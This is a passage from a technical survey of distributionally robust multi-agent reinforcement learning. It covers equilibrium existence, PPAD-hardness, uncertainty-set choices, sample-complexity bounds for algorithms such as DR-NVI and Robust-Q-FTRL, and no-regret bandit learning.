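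An infinite-horizon game has no last step to work backward from. For discounted games, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ with γ below 1, Kardeş and colleagues instead apply a fixed-point argument to all states at once. They assume finitely many players, states and actions, and bounded uncertainty sets that don't depend on the players' policies. Discounting gives each player's robust Bellman equation exactly one solution, and Roch and Wang (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* that the proof relies heavily on this.

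McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, loosen the conditions on uncertain rewards in finite-horizon games. The reward sets may change with the policies and need no uniform bound. They require only that expected rewards are bounded below, that the sets vary continuously with the policies, and that each player's worst-case loss is convex in its own strategy.

### Opponents who fear different models

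Linear programming can solve an ordinary two-player zero-sum matrix game. Robustness usually removes the zero-sum property that makes this possible, because the players prepare for different models and their worst-case values then add up to less than zero. Roch and Wang conclude that the robust game has to be treated as a general-sum game.

A small example shows how far the players' interests can shift. Each cell gives the range of possible rewards for the row player, and the column player gets the negative of whatever the row player gets:

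| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 to 2 | −3 to 3 |
| Bottom | −3 to 3 | −2 to 1 |

At the midpoints of these ranges the two players are pure opponents, and they end up at Top–Right. Their worst-case payoffs (row player first) look very different:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |
| Bottom | −3, −3 | −2, −1 |

Both players now want to avoid the two cells with the widest ranges. They both want to coordinate on Top–Left or Bottom–Right, and disagree only about which one.

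The example follows a construction from McMahan and colleagues that works for any two-player game. Let A(a) and B(a) be the two players' payoffs, shifted so that none is positive. The row player receives an uncertain reward between A(a) and −B(a), and the column player receives its negative. Their worst-case rewards are then A(a) and B(a), so the robust equilibria of the zero-sum game are the Nash equilibria of the original one. Any method that solved all robust zero-sum matrix games would therefore solve all two-player games, which makes the robust problem PPAD-hard.

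PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. The search is like walking through a building where every room has at most one entrance and one exit. Someone who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance will eventually reach a dead end, which is the solution, but the building may have exponentially many rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, and a PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard. Most computer scientists doubt that an efficient general method exists, but this concerns the worst case, and many particular games are easy. Approximation helps only to a limited extent, because the recipe leaves equilibrium gaps unchanged, so a very accurate approximate equilibrium is as hard to find as in ordinary games.

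McMahan and colleagues state the same result for uncertain dynamics, with two states and two steps, but their proof has a gap. It puts the uncertain part of the payoff into second-step rewards that depend on second-step actions. The players can choose those actions afresh, so the first step stays zero-sum. A different construction repairs the proof. Let the second step pay the row player 1 in one state and 0 in the other, whatever anyone does. At the first step, joint action a pays the row player A(a) and leads to the paying state with nominal probability p(a), which is at most σ. With a TV radius of σ ≤ ½, the row player fears that the paying state never comes up, and the column player fears that it comes up with probability p(a) + σ. Their worst-case payoffs are

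A(a) and −A(a) − p(a) − σ.

Setting p(a) = −A(a) − B(a) turns the second payoff into B(a) − σ, and the constant σ does not affect any player's choice. Shifting and rescaling the original payoffs brings every p(a) into the allowed range. The problem is therefore PPAD-hard even when both players use TV balls of the same radius.

### Zero-sum games that stay easy

The difficulty in these examples arises because the uncertainty is wider for some joint actions than for others. If every reward can be wrong by the same amount α, each worst-case payoff is α lower, and the original linear programme still works.

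Contamination sets have a similar property for dynamics when both players use the same θ. Suppose that the players' robust values at step h + 1 are W and c − W, for some constant c. For any joint action the two worst-case payoffs then add up to

[r + (1 − θ)P⁰W + θ min W] + [−r + c − (1 − θ)P⁰W − θ max W] = c − θ span(W).

This sum is the same for every state and joint action, so the game at each step is zero-sum up to a constant. Backward induction with one linear programme per state therefore finds a robust Nash equilibrium. TV balls lack this property because a probability can't fall below zero. In the construction above, that bound limits how far the worst case can lower the row player's expected value.

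McMahan and colleagues use regularised games to find another tractable class. In a regularised game, each player's payoff includes a penalty that depends on how the players randomise. When rewards are uncertain, a player's worst-case payoff is its nominal payoff minus the largest expected loss that the uncertainty set allows. Treating that loss as the penalty gives a regularised game with the same equilibria. The equivalence holds for s-rectangular sets, and backward induction extends it from matrix games to Markov games.

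For example, suppose that an agent's two actions have nominal payoffs of 0.2 and 0 against the opponent's current strategy. The errors e₁ and e₂ in these payoffs can take any values with e₁² + e₂² ≤ 1. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its worst-case payoff is

0.2x − √(x² + (1 − x)²).

The square root is the penalty, and it is largest when the agent always takes the same action. The best choice, x = 4/7, guarantees −0.6, while always taking the first action guarantees only −0.8.

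If this limit on the errors applies separately to each action of the opponent, the penalty depends only on the agent's own strategy. McMahan and colleagues call a zero-sum game efficiently player-decomposable if each penalty splits into a part for each player's strategy, and both parts are strongly convex and easy to compute. The opponent's part can't influence the player's choice, so it drops out. What remains is a zero-sum regularised game, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. (The matrix norm printed in the paper's own example gives a product of the two strategies, which doesn't split. The limit described here does.)

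These results are less useful for uncertain dynamics. The equivalence still holds, with a penalty that also depends on future values, but for (s, a)-rectangular sets that penalty is just the average robust backup with its sign reversed. In that case, the regularised game is the robust game in different notation. The decomposable class covers only uncertain rewards.

McMahan and colleagues also argue that common regularisers, such as the entropy bonus that many training algorithms use to keep policies random, produce provably robust policies. With entropy, however, the uncertainty set depends on the policy. The more often an agent takes an action, the lower the rewards the set includes for that action. This guarantee is therefore weak evidence that the agents would cope with a particular error in the simulator.

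A stricter definition of robustness can make an equilibrium easier to compute, but such an equilibrium may not exist. An ex-post equilibrium must remain an equilibrium whichever payoffs in the uncertainty set are the true ones. Guo, Curmei and colleagues (2020) show in *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that linear programming finds one efficiently in one-shot zero-sum games made up of pairwise interactions. But the fishing game has no ex-post equilibrium if p could be either 0.049 or 0.051, because it has only one equilibrium at each value and the two are different.

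### Methods for general games

For games outside these classes, Kardeş and colleagues formulate finding an equilibrium as an optimisation problem. In *On discounted stochastic games with incomplete information on payoffs*, Kardeş does the same for a related model and shows that a global optimum yields an equilibrium. A solver that stops at a local optimum is not guaranteed to find one.

Zhang and colleagues instead use robust Nash Q-learning, a learning algorithm that keeps a table of estimated robust values for each agent, state and joint action. After each transition, it solves the one-shot game whose payoffs are the table's values at the next state, and moves the old entry towards the worst-case reward plus the discounted equilibrium value of that game. They prove that the table converges to the values of a robust Nash equilibrium, but only in the limit and under restrictive conditions.

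The approach builds on the Nash Q-learning of Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, whose 2003 convergence theorem relies on restrictive conditions. The algorithm must visit every state and joint action infinitely often. Either every one-shot game that arises during learning must also have a global optimum, where all agents get their highest possible payoff at once, or every one must have a saddle point, an equilibrium where no agent is hurt if the others deviate. These conditions suit agents with the same goals or pure opponents, respectively. The coordination example above has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point, although its rewards are zero-sum under every model. Each update also requires a Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm must repeatedly solve a PPAD-hard problem. The theorem covers uncertainty only in the rewards, so it gives no guarantee for a simulator with the wrong dynamics.

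### Long-run average reward

Roch and Wang study robust games in which each agent maximises its worst-case average reward per step. This objective suits systems that may run indefinitely, such as a warehouse fleet or a communication network, where there may be no reason to value today's reward above next month's. Without discounting, the first few steps can determine which part of the state space the agents occupy forever, and a tiny change of policy can change the average abruptly.

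Stationary equilibria can fail to exist for this reason even without uncertainty. In the Big Match, which Dean Gillette described in 1957, player 2 picks 0 or 1 each round and player 1 guesses the number. Player 1 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The first time player 1 guesses 1, the game freezes and that round's payoff repeats forever. If player 1 uses a stationary policy, player 2 can hold player 1's average payoff to zero by always picking 0 if the policy gives any chance of guessing 1, and by always picking 1 otherwise. But player 1 can get at least ½ against any fixed stationary policy of player 2, so no pair of stationary policies is an equilibrium.

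The three-state robust game that Roch and Wang give as an example without an equilibrium does have one. Their proof uses the negative of player 1's worst case for player 2, but their definition gives player 2 its own worst case. Under that definition, the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose their actions by tossing fair coins. Their general claim that a robust game can lack an equilibrium still holds, because the Big Match has none and is a robust game whose uncertainty set contains a single model.

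For average reward, a robust equilibrium has been proved to exist under either of two assumptions, both with convex, compact (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty sets. The simpler assumption is irreducibility, which means that under every deterministic joint policy and every model in the uncertainty set, the agents can get from any state to any other. The robust Bellman equation for average reward then has a solution, unique up to an added constant, and the proof uses this to apply Kakutani's theorem. The other assumption, weak communication, requires only that each agent can travel between the recurring states under some policy of its own, but the proof then also assumes that the optimal robust Bellman equation has a unique solution up to a constant.

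Irreducibility is a strong assumption when the uncertainty sets are TV balls. If the probability of entering a fault state from any other state is 0.05, a radius of 0.1 allows a model in which the system never enters it, and the assumption fails. Contamination sets with θ below 1 avoid this problem because every model in them keeps all the transitions that the nominal model allows.

Roch and Wang also show that, in irreducible games, discounted robust equilibria approach average-reward ones as γ approaches 1. A designer can therefore use methods for discounted games, though these still have to find a Nash equilibrium. They give two direct algorithms as well. Robust Nash iteration converges to an equilibrium under extra assumptions that hold for some cooperative games, but it requires computing a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game at each state in every round. Robust TD descent avoids that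 step by minimising a measure of how far the policies are from equilibrium. It is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point of a smoothed version of this measure, and that point need not be an equilibrium.

### What a mediator makes possible

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria avoid the computational obstacle because they can be found by linear programming. With (s, a)-rectangular sets and the next step's values fixed, the payoffs M_i(a) at a state are constants, so the inequalities that define both equilibria are linear in x, the probability distribution over joint actions. A Nash equilibrium also requires x to be a product of independent strategies, which is not a linear constraint. Since a Nash equilibrium always exists and satisfies the weaker conditions, the linear programme always has a solution.

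Solving one programme per state, from the last step to the first, gives an equilibrium of the whole game. If an agent can't gain by deviating from step h + 1 on, any such deviation gives it continuation values no higher than the equilibrium ones. Lower continuation values never raise a robust backup, so the inequality at step h ensures that the agent can't gain by deviating from step h on either. The argument holds for any number of agents, whether or not rewards are zero-sum. With s-rectangular sets the inequalities are no longer linear, and the method does not apply.

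The programme has one variable per joint action. Solving it is efficient relative to the size of the full payoff table, but that table grows exponentially with the number of agents. Simple learning rules can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium without solving the programme. Wang cites this and the computational hardness of Nash equilibria as reasons to target coarse correlated equilibria.

The relaxation requires a coordinating device. In the coordination example, a public coin toss between Top–Left and Bottom–Right gives each player a worst-case payoff of −1.5. If the players lose access to the public toss and each tosses its own coin, both worst-case payoffs drop to −2.25. Software agents can use a shared random seed instead of a mediator in a coarse correlated equilibrium, because they decide whether to opt out before the draw. A correlated equilibrium may need private recommendations,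 since an agent that can work out the others' actions from the seed may gain by changing its own action.

A coarse correlated equilibrium also assumes that agents follow their recommendations after hearing them, even when they have a reason to disobey, as the column agent does in the three-column game of the first section.

Agents in equilibrium may still do badly. Each is guaranteed only the worst-case payoff it could secure if all the others joined forces against it, which may be very little. Suppose two teammates each earn 10 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing Y is an equilibrium. A designer who solves the linear programme can avoid this outcome by selecting the equilibrium distribution with the highest total worst-case payoff. Doing this state by state may still not give the highest total for the whole game, because the values chosen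 at later steps change what the agents are willing to do earlier. Simple learning rules do not let the designer select an equilibrium, and may settle on Y.

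## How many simulator samples a robust equilibrium needs

Linear programming finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium when the nominal model is known. A developer who has only a simulator must first estimate the model, and the estimation errors carry over into the equilibrium. Shi and colleagues showed that, if the simulator can start from any state and joint action, SH³D∏A_i/ε² transitions are enough for their algorithm, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here ∏A_i is the number of joint actions and D = min{H, 1/min σ_i}. This is no more data than the comparable method needs for an ordinary Markov game, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of agents.

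### The algorithm

Distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI) adapts a method for ordinary Markov games. The rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, are known, so only the transitions have to be learned.

1. For every state, joint action and step, draw N next states from the simulator.
2. Estimate each row of the nominal model by the observed frequencies.
3. Starting from the last step, compute each agent's robust payoff (reward plus robust backup) for every state and joint action, using the estimated rows and the dual form of the TV backup.
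4. At each state, find an equilibrium of the one-step game with these payoffs. Store it as the policy, and use each agent's expected payoff as its value when processing the step before.

The output is a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, depending on the solver used in the last stage. The same sample bound covers all three because it is on the number of transitions, not computing time. For Nash equilibria, the solver still has to solve a PPAD-hard problem at each state.

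DR-NVI fixes its sampling plan in advance and samples a joint action that no sensible agent would take as often as one that matters in every equilibrium.

### The upper bound

The guarantee holds for TV sets with any radii between 0 and 1 (excluding 0) and for any accuracy ε up to √D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the equilibrium gap is at most ε if the total number of transitions is at least

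C · (SH³D∏A_i / ε²) · log(18 S∏A_i mHN/δ),

where C is a constant. The bound is easier to read as a number of rows times a number of samples per row. There are HS∏A_i rows, one for each step, state and joint action, and each needs about H²D/ε² samples. Halving ε therefore quadruples the cost. The logarithm contains the number of joint actions too, but this adds little, since the logarithm of ∏A_i grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

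DR-NVI returns an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, so no agent can gain by deviating in that game. In the true game, an agent can gain at most the combined error in the estimated values of the learned policy and of the best deviation from it. The proof therefore only needs to bound those two errors.

In the dual form, a single backup at step h is the maximum, over a cap α, of an ordinary average of capped values minus a term that doesn't depend on the data. The error in the maximum is no larger than the largest error in those averages, so taking the worst case does not magnify the sampling error. The algorithm also doesn't need an accurate estimate of the whole row, which would increase the number of samples by a factor that grows with S. The error is about √(Var/N), where Var is the variance of the next state's value. This error estimate requires the values to be independent of the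 samples being averaged. They are, because the algorithm works backwards and computes the values at step h + 1 entirely from samples drawn for steps after h.

The errors then accumulate over H steps. Values at different states differ by at most D, so a crude calculation allows an error of order D/√N at each step and HD/√N in total, which would require H²D²/ε² samples per row. The proof saves a factor of D by showing that the variances can't all be large. It uses the square of the gap between an agent's value at the current state and its value at the worst state. This square is zero at the end of the game. Randomness raises its expected value at each step by the variance, and only rewards lower it, by at most about 2D per step. The variances along a path of play therefore add up to order HD, not HD². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total error is of order √(H · HD/N), and setting this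 equal to ε gives N of order H²D/ε².

This term determines the number of samples needed when ε ≤ √D. For larger ε, a smaller term in the error still requires about H² samples per row.

### The lower bound

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how many samples of this kind any method needs. If the total is below a small constant times SH³D·A_*/ε², then for every method, their constructed family contains at least one game on which the method's gap exceeds ε with probability at least 1/8. Here A_* is the largest number of actions that any one agent has.

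The conditions are narrower than those for the upper bound. The horizon H must exceed 16 ln 2, or about 11.1, and the radii must stay a fixed distance below 1. The accuracy ε can be anything up to 1 for most radii, but if the radius is below about 1/(8H), the result covers only values of ε below about 1/(4H). The sampling plan must also be fixed in advance, so, as Wang points out, the theorem does not cover a learner that chooses its next query after seeing earlier results.

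In the hard games, only one agent has a real choice. Its states come in pairs, x and y. It earns 1 per step in y and nothing in x. From x, its actions lead to y with a probability slightly above σ. At each step, one action is better than the other by a tiny amount Δ, and a hidden string of H bits determines which. Nature can reduce the probability of reaching y by σ, which leaves the agent almost no chance of leaving x, so it keeps facing the same choice until the end.

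For radii above roughly 1/H, the scaling follows from a short calculation. Being in y is worth about 1/σ more than being in x. Choosing wrongly at a fixed fraction of the steps therefore lowers the value by about HΔ/σ, which equals ε when Δ is about σε/H. A learner needs about σ/Δ² tosses, or H²/(σε²), to tell apart two coins whose probabilities are both near σ and differ by Δ. It has to do this at each of H steps and for every state and action, which gives SH³A_*/(σε²) in total. The condition on H ensures that the family contains enough different strings for the argument to work.

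The proof establishes slightly less than the theorem states, in two ways. First, it uses the radius of the agent with the most actions, so it gives the stated D only if that agent also has the smallest radius, as it does when all radii are equal. Second, the construction has 2SA_* states with two actions each, so it shows that the number of samples needed grows with the number of state–action pairs but does not isolate the effect of A_*. The usual way to isolate that effect is to give each state A_* actions, one slightly better than the rest, which should lead to the same formula.

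### Two, four and eight agents

Suppose that a game has 100 states, ten steps and five actions per agent, that every agent has a TV radius of 0.2, and that the target gap is 0.5. No agent can earn more than 10 in total, so this gap is 5% of the largest possible return. Here D = min{10, 1/0.2} = 5, and each row needs about

H²D/ε² = 100 × 5 / 0.25 = 2,000 samples.

The leading terms of the two bounds, without constants or logarithms, are:

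| Agents | Joint actions | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 million | 10 million | 5 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.25 billion | 10 million | 125 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 781 billion | 10 million | 78,125 |

The lower-bound column uses a horizon of 10, just below the 11.1 that the theorem requires, so the theorem does not strictly apply. At a horizon of 12, the entry would be 17 million.

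A simulator that returns a million transitions per second would produce the two-agent data in 50 seconds and the four-agent data in about 21 minutes. The eight-agent data would take nine days, and the ten-agent data would take more than seven months.

The actual guarantee requires far more samples because of its constants. The proof bounds the gap by 36 times the square root of H²D/N times the logarithm. With two agents and δ = 0.05, this requires about 90 million samples per row instead of 2,000, and more than two trillion in total. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and a real run might well succeed with a small fraction of this number. The formulas are useful for predicting how the number of samples needed changes with the size of the game, but not for deciding how many to collect.

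Shi and colleagues call DR-NVI near-optimal in the number of states, the horizon, the accuracy and the radii, and the two bounds do match in all four. When only one agent has more than one action, the bounds match fully up to logarithmic factors, which settles the finite-horizon single-agent problem to that precision. Otherwise they differ in how they depend on joint actions, and in the eight-agent example this difference matters more than everything else.

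The ratio alone does not show which bound is loose. The hard games used for the lower bound have only one active agent, so that bound cannot account for any extra samples needed because agents interact. For coarse correlated equilibria, later algorithms avoid the factor ∏A_i, though their bounds have higher powers of other quantities, so the upper bound is loose when the number of joint actions is large enough. For Nash equilibria, the lower bound may be the looser one, since Wang notes that learning a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples in the number of agents even in ordinary Markov games.

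### The earlier bound

The best previous result came from Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with recorded data, which is a harder setting, and Shi and colleagues translated their bound into the simulator setting as

S⁴(∏A_i)³H⁴/ε².

In the two-agent example, the older bound is about 6 × 10¹⁶ transitions, more than a billion times the figure for DR-NVI. The difference grows with the number of agents because the older bound contains the cube of the number of joint actions.

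This factor reflects differences between the two analyses more than how the algorithms would perform. Both methods estimate a transition model, and both error bounds shrink with the inverse square root of the amount of data. Blanchet and colleagues sought a general principle that also applies to very large state spaces and incomplete data, and they did not optimize their result for small games with a perfect simulator. Nobody has to collect as many samples as the translated bound requires in practice, but it was the best guarantee available before DR-NVI.

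### Why a larger radius can reduce the cost

For ordinary Markov games, the corresponding method needs SH⁴∏A_i/ε² transitions under the same sampling plan. The robust bound has D in place of one factor of H. The two bounds are the same if the smallest radius, min σ_i, is below 1/H. If it is larger than 1/H, the robust bound is lower by a factor of H·min σ_i.

In the two-agent example, the ordinary bound is 100 million samples. The robust bound is the same at a radius of 0.05 or 0.1, but drops to 50 million at 0.2 and 20 million at 0.5. The smallest radius determines D, so if one agent uses 0.5 and the other 0.05, the robust bound is still 100 million.

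The reduction comes from the shorter effective horizon, which leaves the learner less to estimate. When every radius is 1, the agents ignore the future and the known rewards alone determine an equilibrium. The learner then needs no samples, although the upper bound is still SH³∏A_i/ε². The lower bound doesn't contradict this because it excludes radii close to 1.

So robustness to TV errors does not increase the sample bound when both learners use a fixed sampling plan. This condition matters with many agents, because methods for ordinary games that choose their samples adaptively had already removed the factor ∏A_i from the bound, and DR-NVI needs far more samples than those methods.

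### Cheaper to learn, but no better in the simulator

The gap ε measures the distance from a robust equilibrium, and each radius defines a different equilibrium. A larger radius defines one that depends less on the dynamics, so it takes fewer samples to approximate, but the resulting policy isn't necessarily better.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 now and nothing afterward, or take nothing now and move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at the next step. The worst state gives 0. With a TV radius of σ, waiting guarantees only 1 − σ, so an agent with a radius of 0.6 takes the 0.5. If the simulator is accurate, the agent could double its return to 1 by waiting. Its equilibrium gap is still zero, because the gap is measured in worst-case returns.

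A small experiment in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* shows the same trade-off with learned policies. It compares a robust algorithm, run with a radius of 0.25, with an ordinary one in a two-step game played by two agents with identical rewards. The ordinary algorithm did better when the test environment matched the training environment. As the mismatch grew, its performance fell significantly, while the robust policy's stayed more stable. The game was designed to separate the two methods, so the experiment shows that the trade-off exists but not how large it would be in a realistic task.

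A developer should therefore choose the radius based on how wrong the simulator might be, even if a larger radius would require fewer samples.

### Chi-square sets can cost more

The saving depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares TV and chi-square sets for a single agent with discounted rewards, where 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. An ordinary learner needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to constants and logarithms. With TV sets the requirement is never higher, and it falls as the radius grows, as in the multi-agent bound.

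With chi-square sets and a radius σ of around 1, the upper and lower bounds agree that the requirement is SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). This is more than ordinary learning needs by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. A chi-square radius can be any positive number, and for very large radii the lower bound is SAσ/ε², which grows without limit as σ increases. The requirement at radii below about 1 − γ is still an open question, because the lower bound there is the same as for ordinary learning while the upper bound keeps the extra factor.

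One reason for the difference is that chi-square sets magnify estimation errors for rare events. If a disaster has nominal probability p, a chi-square adversary with radius σ can raise it to p + √(σp(1 − p)), as long as this doesn't exceed 1. With σ = 1, a nominal probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.11, and 0.02 becomes 0.16. An error of 0.01 in the nominal probability therefore becomes an error of about 0.05 in the worst-case probability, and the magnification grows as p approaches zero. A TV adversary adds the same σ to both probabilities, so the error stays at 0.01.

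The DR-NVI theorem covers only TV sets, and Shi and colleagues leave other distances to future work. Single-agent problems are a special case of Markov games, so the single-agent lower bounds for chi-square sets also apply to discounted robust Markov games.

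## Removing the exponential dependence on the number of agents

DR-NVI samples every joint action because it estimates the whole payoff matrix at each state. In ordinary Markov games, earlier algorithms found coarse correlated equilibria without estimating that matrix. They give each agent its own learning rule and sample only the joint actions the agents play. This is harder in the robust setting because a single sampled transition no longer gives an unbiased estimate of an agent's payoff. Two solutions change the uncertainty set. A third, from November 2026, keeps the standard TV set but needs many more samples when there are few agents.

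### No-regret learning

Take a game with one state and one step, and let the agents play it T times. In round t each agent i draws an action from a mixed strategy x_{i,t}, which it adjusts as it learns. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did:

max over b of Σ_t u_i(b, x_{−i,t}) − Σ_t u_i(x_t),

where u_i is the expected payoff. Suppose that every agent's regret is at most εT. A mediator can then pick one of the T rounds at random and have the agents play their strategies from that round, without telling them which one it is. Dividing the regret by T gives exactly the inequality that defines a coarse correlated equilibrium, with a gap of at most ε.

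An agent can learn with low regret even under bandit feedback, where it sees only the payoff of the action it has just played. It divides each loss it observes by the probability with which it played that action. If it plays an action with probability 0.2 and loses 0.5, it records a loss of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for that action and zero for all the others. It plays the action in a fifth of the rounds, so the recorded loss averages 0.5, the action's actual loss. The agent then moves probability towards actions with low recorded losses.

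With such a rule, regret grows like √(A_i T), so about A_i/ε² rounds bring the average regret down to ε. All agents learn from the same rounds, so A_*/ε² rounds are enough for all of them, up to constants and logarithms. With ten agents, ten actions each and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,000 rounds in a game with ten billion joint actions. The agents never try most of these joint actions, because each agent only needs to learn how its own actions do on average against the others' play. The method doesn't give a Nash equilibrium, because the random choice of round correlates the agents' actions.

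*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to Markov games, where an agent's payoff also includes the value of the next state. V-learning runs a separate bandit rule at each state and step, and feeds it the reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. It stores one value per agent, state and step, and none for joint actions. About SA_*H⁵/ε² episodes are enough to learn a coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium takes A_* times as many, because the rule must also have low regret against swapping one action for another. To play the result, the agents share a random seed so that they all replay strategies from the same past episodes.

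The Q-FTRL algorithm, which Gen Li and co-authors published in 2022, needs about SH⁴ΣA_i/ε² transitions when it can use a simulator that starts from any state. Here ΣA_i is the sum of the agents' numbers of actions. In the previous section's example (100 states, ten steps, five actions per agent and a target gap of 0.5), eight agents would need 160 million transitions.

### Why one next state is not enough

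These algorithms depend on the fact that if the next state s′ is drawn from the row p, its value u(s′) has mean pu. The reward plus the value of one sampled next state is therefore an unbiased estimate of the payoff. A single estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many rounds.

A robust payoff contains the backup B_σ(p, u) instead of pu, and no function of a single next state has an average equal to the backup for every row p. Wang proves this with the two-state example from the section on uncertainty sets, in which σ = ½ and the states are worth 0 and 1. An action that always leads to the bad state has a backup of 0, so the function must equal 0 at that state. An action that always leads to the good state has a backup of ½, so the function must equal ½ at that state. For an action that leads to each state half the time, the function then averages ¼, but the backup is 0.

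Drawing a batch of next states and computing the backup of the observed frequencies still gives a biased estimate, though larger batches reduce the bias. For the fifty-fifty action, where the correct value is 0, the estimate averages 0.25 with one sample, 0.094 with four and 0.020 with 100. The bias is never downward because the backup is a convex function of the row, so agents would tend to overestimate their worst-case value. Playing more rounds doesn't help, because every round has the same bias. DR-NVI avoids the problem by estimating the row of every joint action accurately, which takes a number of samples proportional to ∏A_i.

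*Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to avoid this exponential dependence. Its version of V-learning finds a robust correlated equilibrium in about SA_*²H⁵/ε² episodes, provided that the diameter of the uncertainty set is at most ε/(SH²). In the running example this limit is 0.00005. For sets this small, robustness hardly matters, because an ordinary correlated equilibrium is already robust to within ε/2. Even if all S probabilities in a row changed by the full ε/(SH²), the row would move by at most ε/(2H²) in TV distance, which changes any policy's return by less than ε/2 over H steps.

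A second theorem in the same paper allows diameters up to p_min/H, where p_min is a lower bound on the probability of visiting each state. With 100 states p_min can't exceed 0.01, so the diameter still has to be below 0.001. Wang points out that both theorems also assume an accurate estimator of the robust backup, and obtaining one is the hard part.

### Robust-Q-FTRL and fictitious sets

The fictitious sets of Shi, Gai and colleagues average the transitions over the other agents' actions before taking the worst case, so the learner can pool samples from different joint actions. To evaluate one of agent i's actions, the learner repeatedly draws the other agents' actions from their current strategies and samples a next state from the simulator. The pooled next states follow exactly the averaged transition distribution at the centre of the uncertainty set.

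Pooling doesn't make the backup linear, so the algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, still needs a batch for each row. It starts at the last step of the game and works backwards, with K iterations at each step. Every iteration does the following for each agent, state and action of that agent:

1. Draw N next states, with a fresh draw of the other agents' actions each time.
2. Compute q, the estimated reward plus the TV backup of the observed frequencies, using the dual form.
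3. Update a running estimate, Q ← (1 − α_k)Q + α_k q, where the weight α_k falls roughly as 1/k.

The agent then sets the probability of each action in proportion to exp(ηQ), where η controls how strongly it favours better actions. This rule is a form of "follow the regularised leader", the FTRL in the algorithm's name. After K iterations, the algorithm sets the agent's value at each state to a weighted average of its estimated payoffs, plus a bonus to cover estimation error, and moves to the previous step. It outputs a weighted list of K strategy combinations for each step.

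The theorem sets N to about H²D/ε² and K to about H³/ε². Multiplying by H steps, S states and ΣA_i actions gives a total of

SH⁶DΣA_i/ε⁴,

for positive radii and a gap ε of at most √D. In the eight-agent example, K is 4,000, N is 2,000 and the total is 320 billion, before constants and logarithms. Shi, Gai and colleagues note that the previous section's lower bound carries over, because only one agent has a choice in its hard games. The two bounds differ by a factor of at least H³/ε², or 4,000 here, and nobody has shown which is closer to the truth.

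The batches estimate a different quantity than DR-NVI does. In the two-state example, Robust-Q-FTRL's estimate approaches the fictitious value of 0, not the standard value of ¼, as it draws more samples. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends the fictitious approach to large state spaces.

### Contamination sets

Jiao and Li (2024) instead replace the TV ball with a contamination set that has the same θ for every agent. One next state is then enough again. The estimate

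(1 − θ)u(s′) + θ min u

averages exactly to the contamination backup. The algorithm can compute min u because it works backwards and already has a value for every state at the next step. According to Wang's comparison of the known bounds, Jiao and Li need about

SH³ min{H, 1/θ} ΣA_i/ε²

transitions. This is the Q-FTRL bound for ordinary games with one factor of H replaced by min{H, 1/θ}. With eight agents and θ = 0.2 it comes to 80 million, half the figure for the ordinary game.

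This efficiency has a simple explanation, which also limits the result's value. At a given step, θ min u is the same for every state and joint action, so it can't influence any agent's choice. This leaves an ordinary game in which the agents multiply future rewards by 1 − θ at each step. A joint policy from which no agent can gain by deviating in that discounted game, starting from any state and step, is therefore a robust equilibrium for the contamination set.

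Agents trained this way don't learn to avoid fragile plans. Suppose one action leads for certain to a state worth 0.5, and another leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 1. With θ = 0.2, both have a worst-case value of 0.4, so a contamination-robust agent is indifferent between them. With a TV radius of 0.2, the safe action is worth 0.4 and the gamble only 0.3, because the worst case takes 0.2 of probability away from the best outcome. An engineer who wants agents to prefer the safe action here needs the TV uncertainty set.

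### The standard TV set

Wang's algorithm keeps a TV ball around the row of every joint action and still avoids sampling them all. It too works backwards. At the last step no transition matters, so it computes an equilibrium from the known rewards. At each earlier step and state, the values at the next step are already fixed, and the agents learn to play the one-shot game of robust payoffs over T rounds. Each round has four stages:

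1. Every agent draws an action from its own current strategy.
2. The learner asks the simulator for n next states from the resulting joint action.
3. Each agent computes the backup of this batch, using its own next-step values and its own radius, and adds its reward.
4. Each agent rescales the result to a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight of the action it played.

The whole batch comes from one joint action, so the agent takes the worst case first and then averages over the other agents' actions, as the standard uncertainty set requires.

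The update in the last stage is EXP3-IX, a bandit rule that Gergely Neu analysed in 2015. An agent that has played action b with probability x(b) and suffered a loss ℓ multiplies the weight of b by

exp(−γℓ/(x(b) + γ)).

It leaves the other weights unchanged, and its next strategy is proportional to the weights. The term ℓ/(x(b) + γ) is the reweighted loss described earlier, with γ added to the denominator. Without γ, a loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.001 would count as 1,000, and a few such events could disrupt the learning. With γ = 0.01, it counts as 91. The rule understates the losses of rarely played actions, which keeps the agent trying them. This is the "implicit exploration" that IX stands for. The algorithm sets γ in proportion to 1/√(A_i T), so the distortion shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

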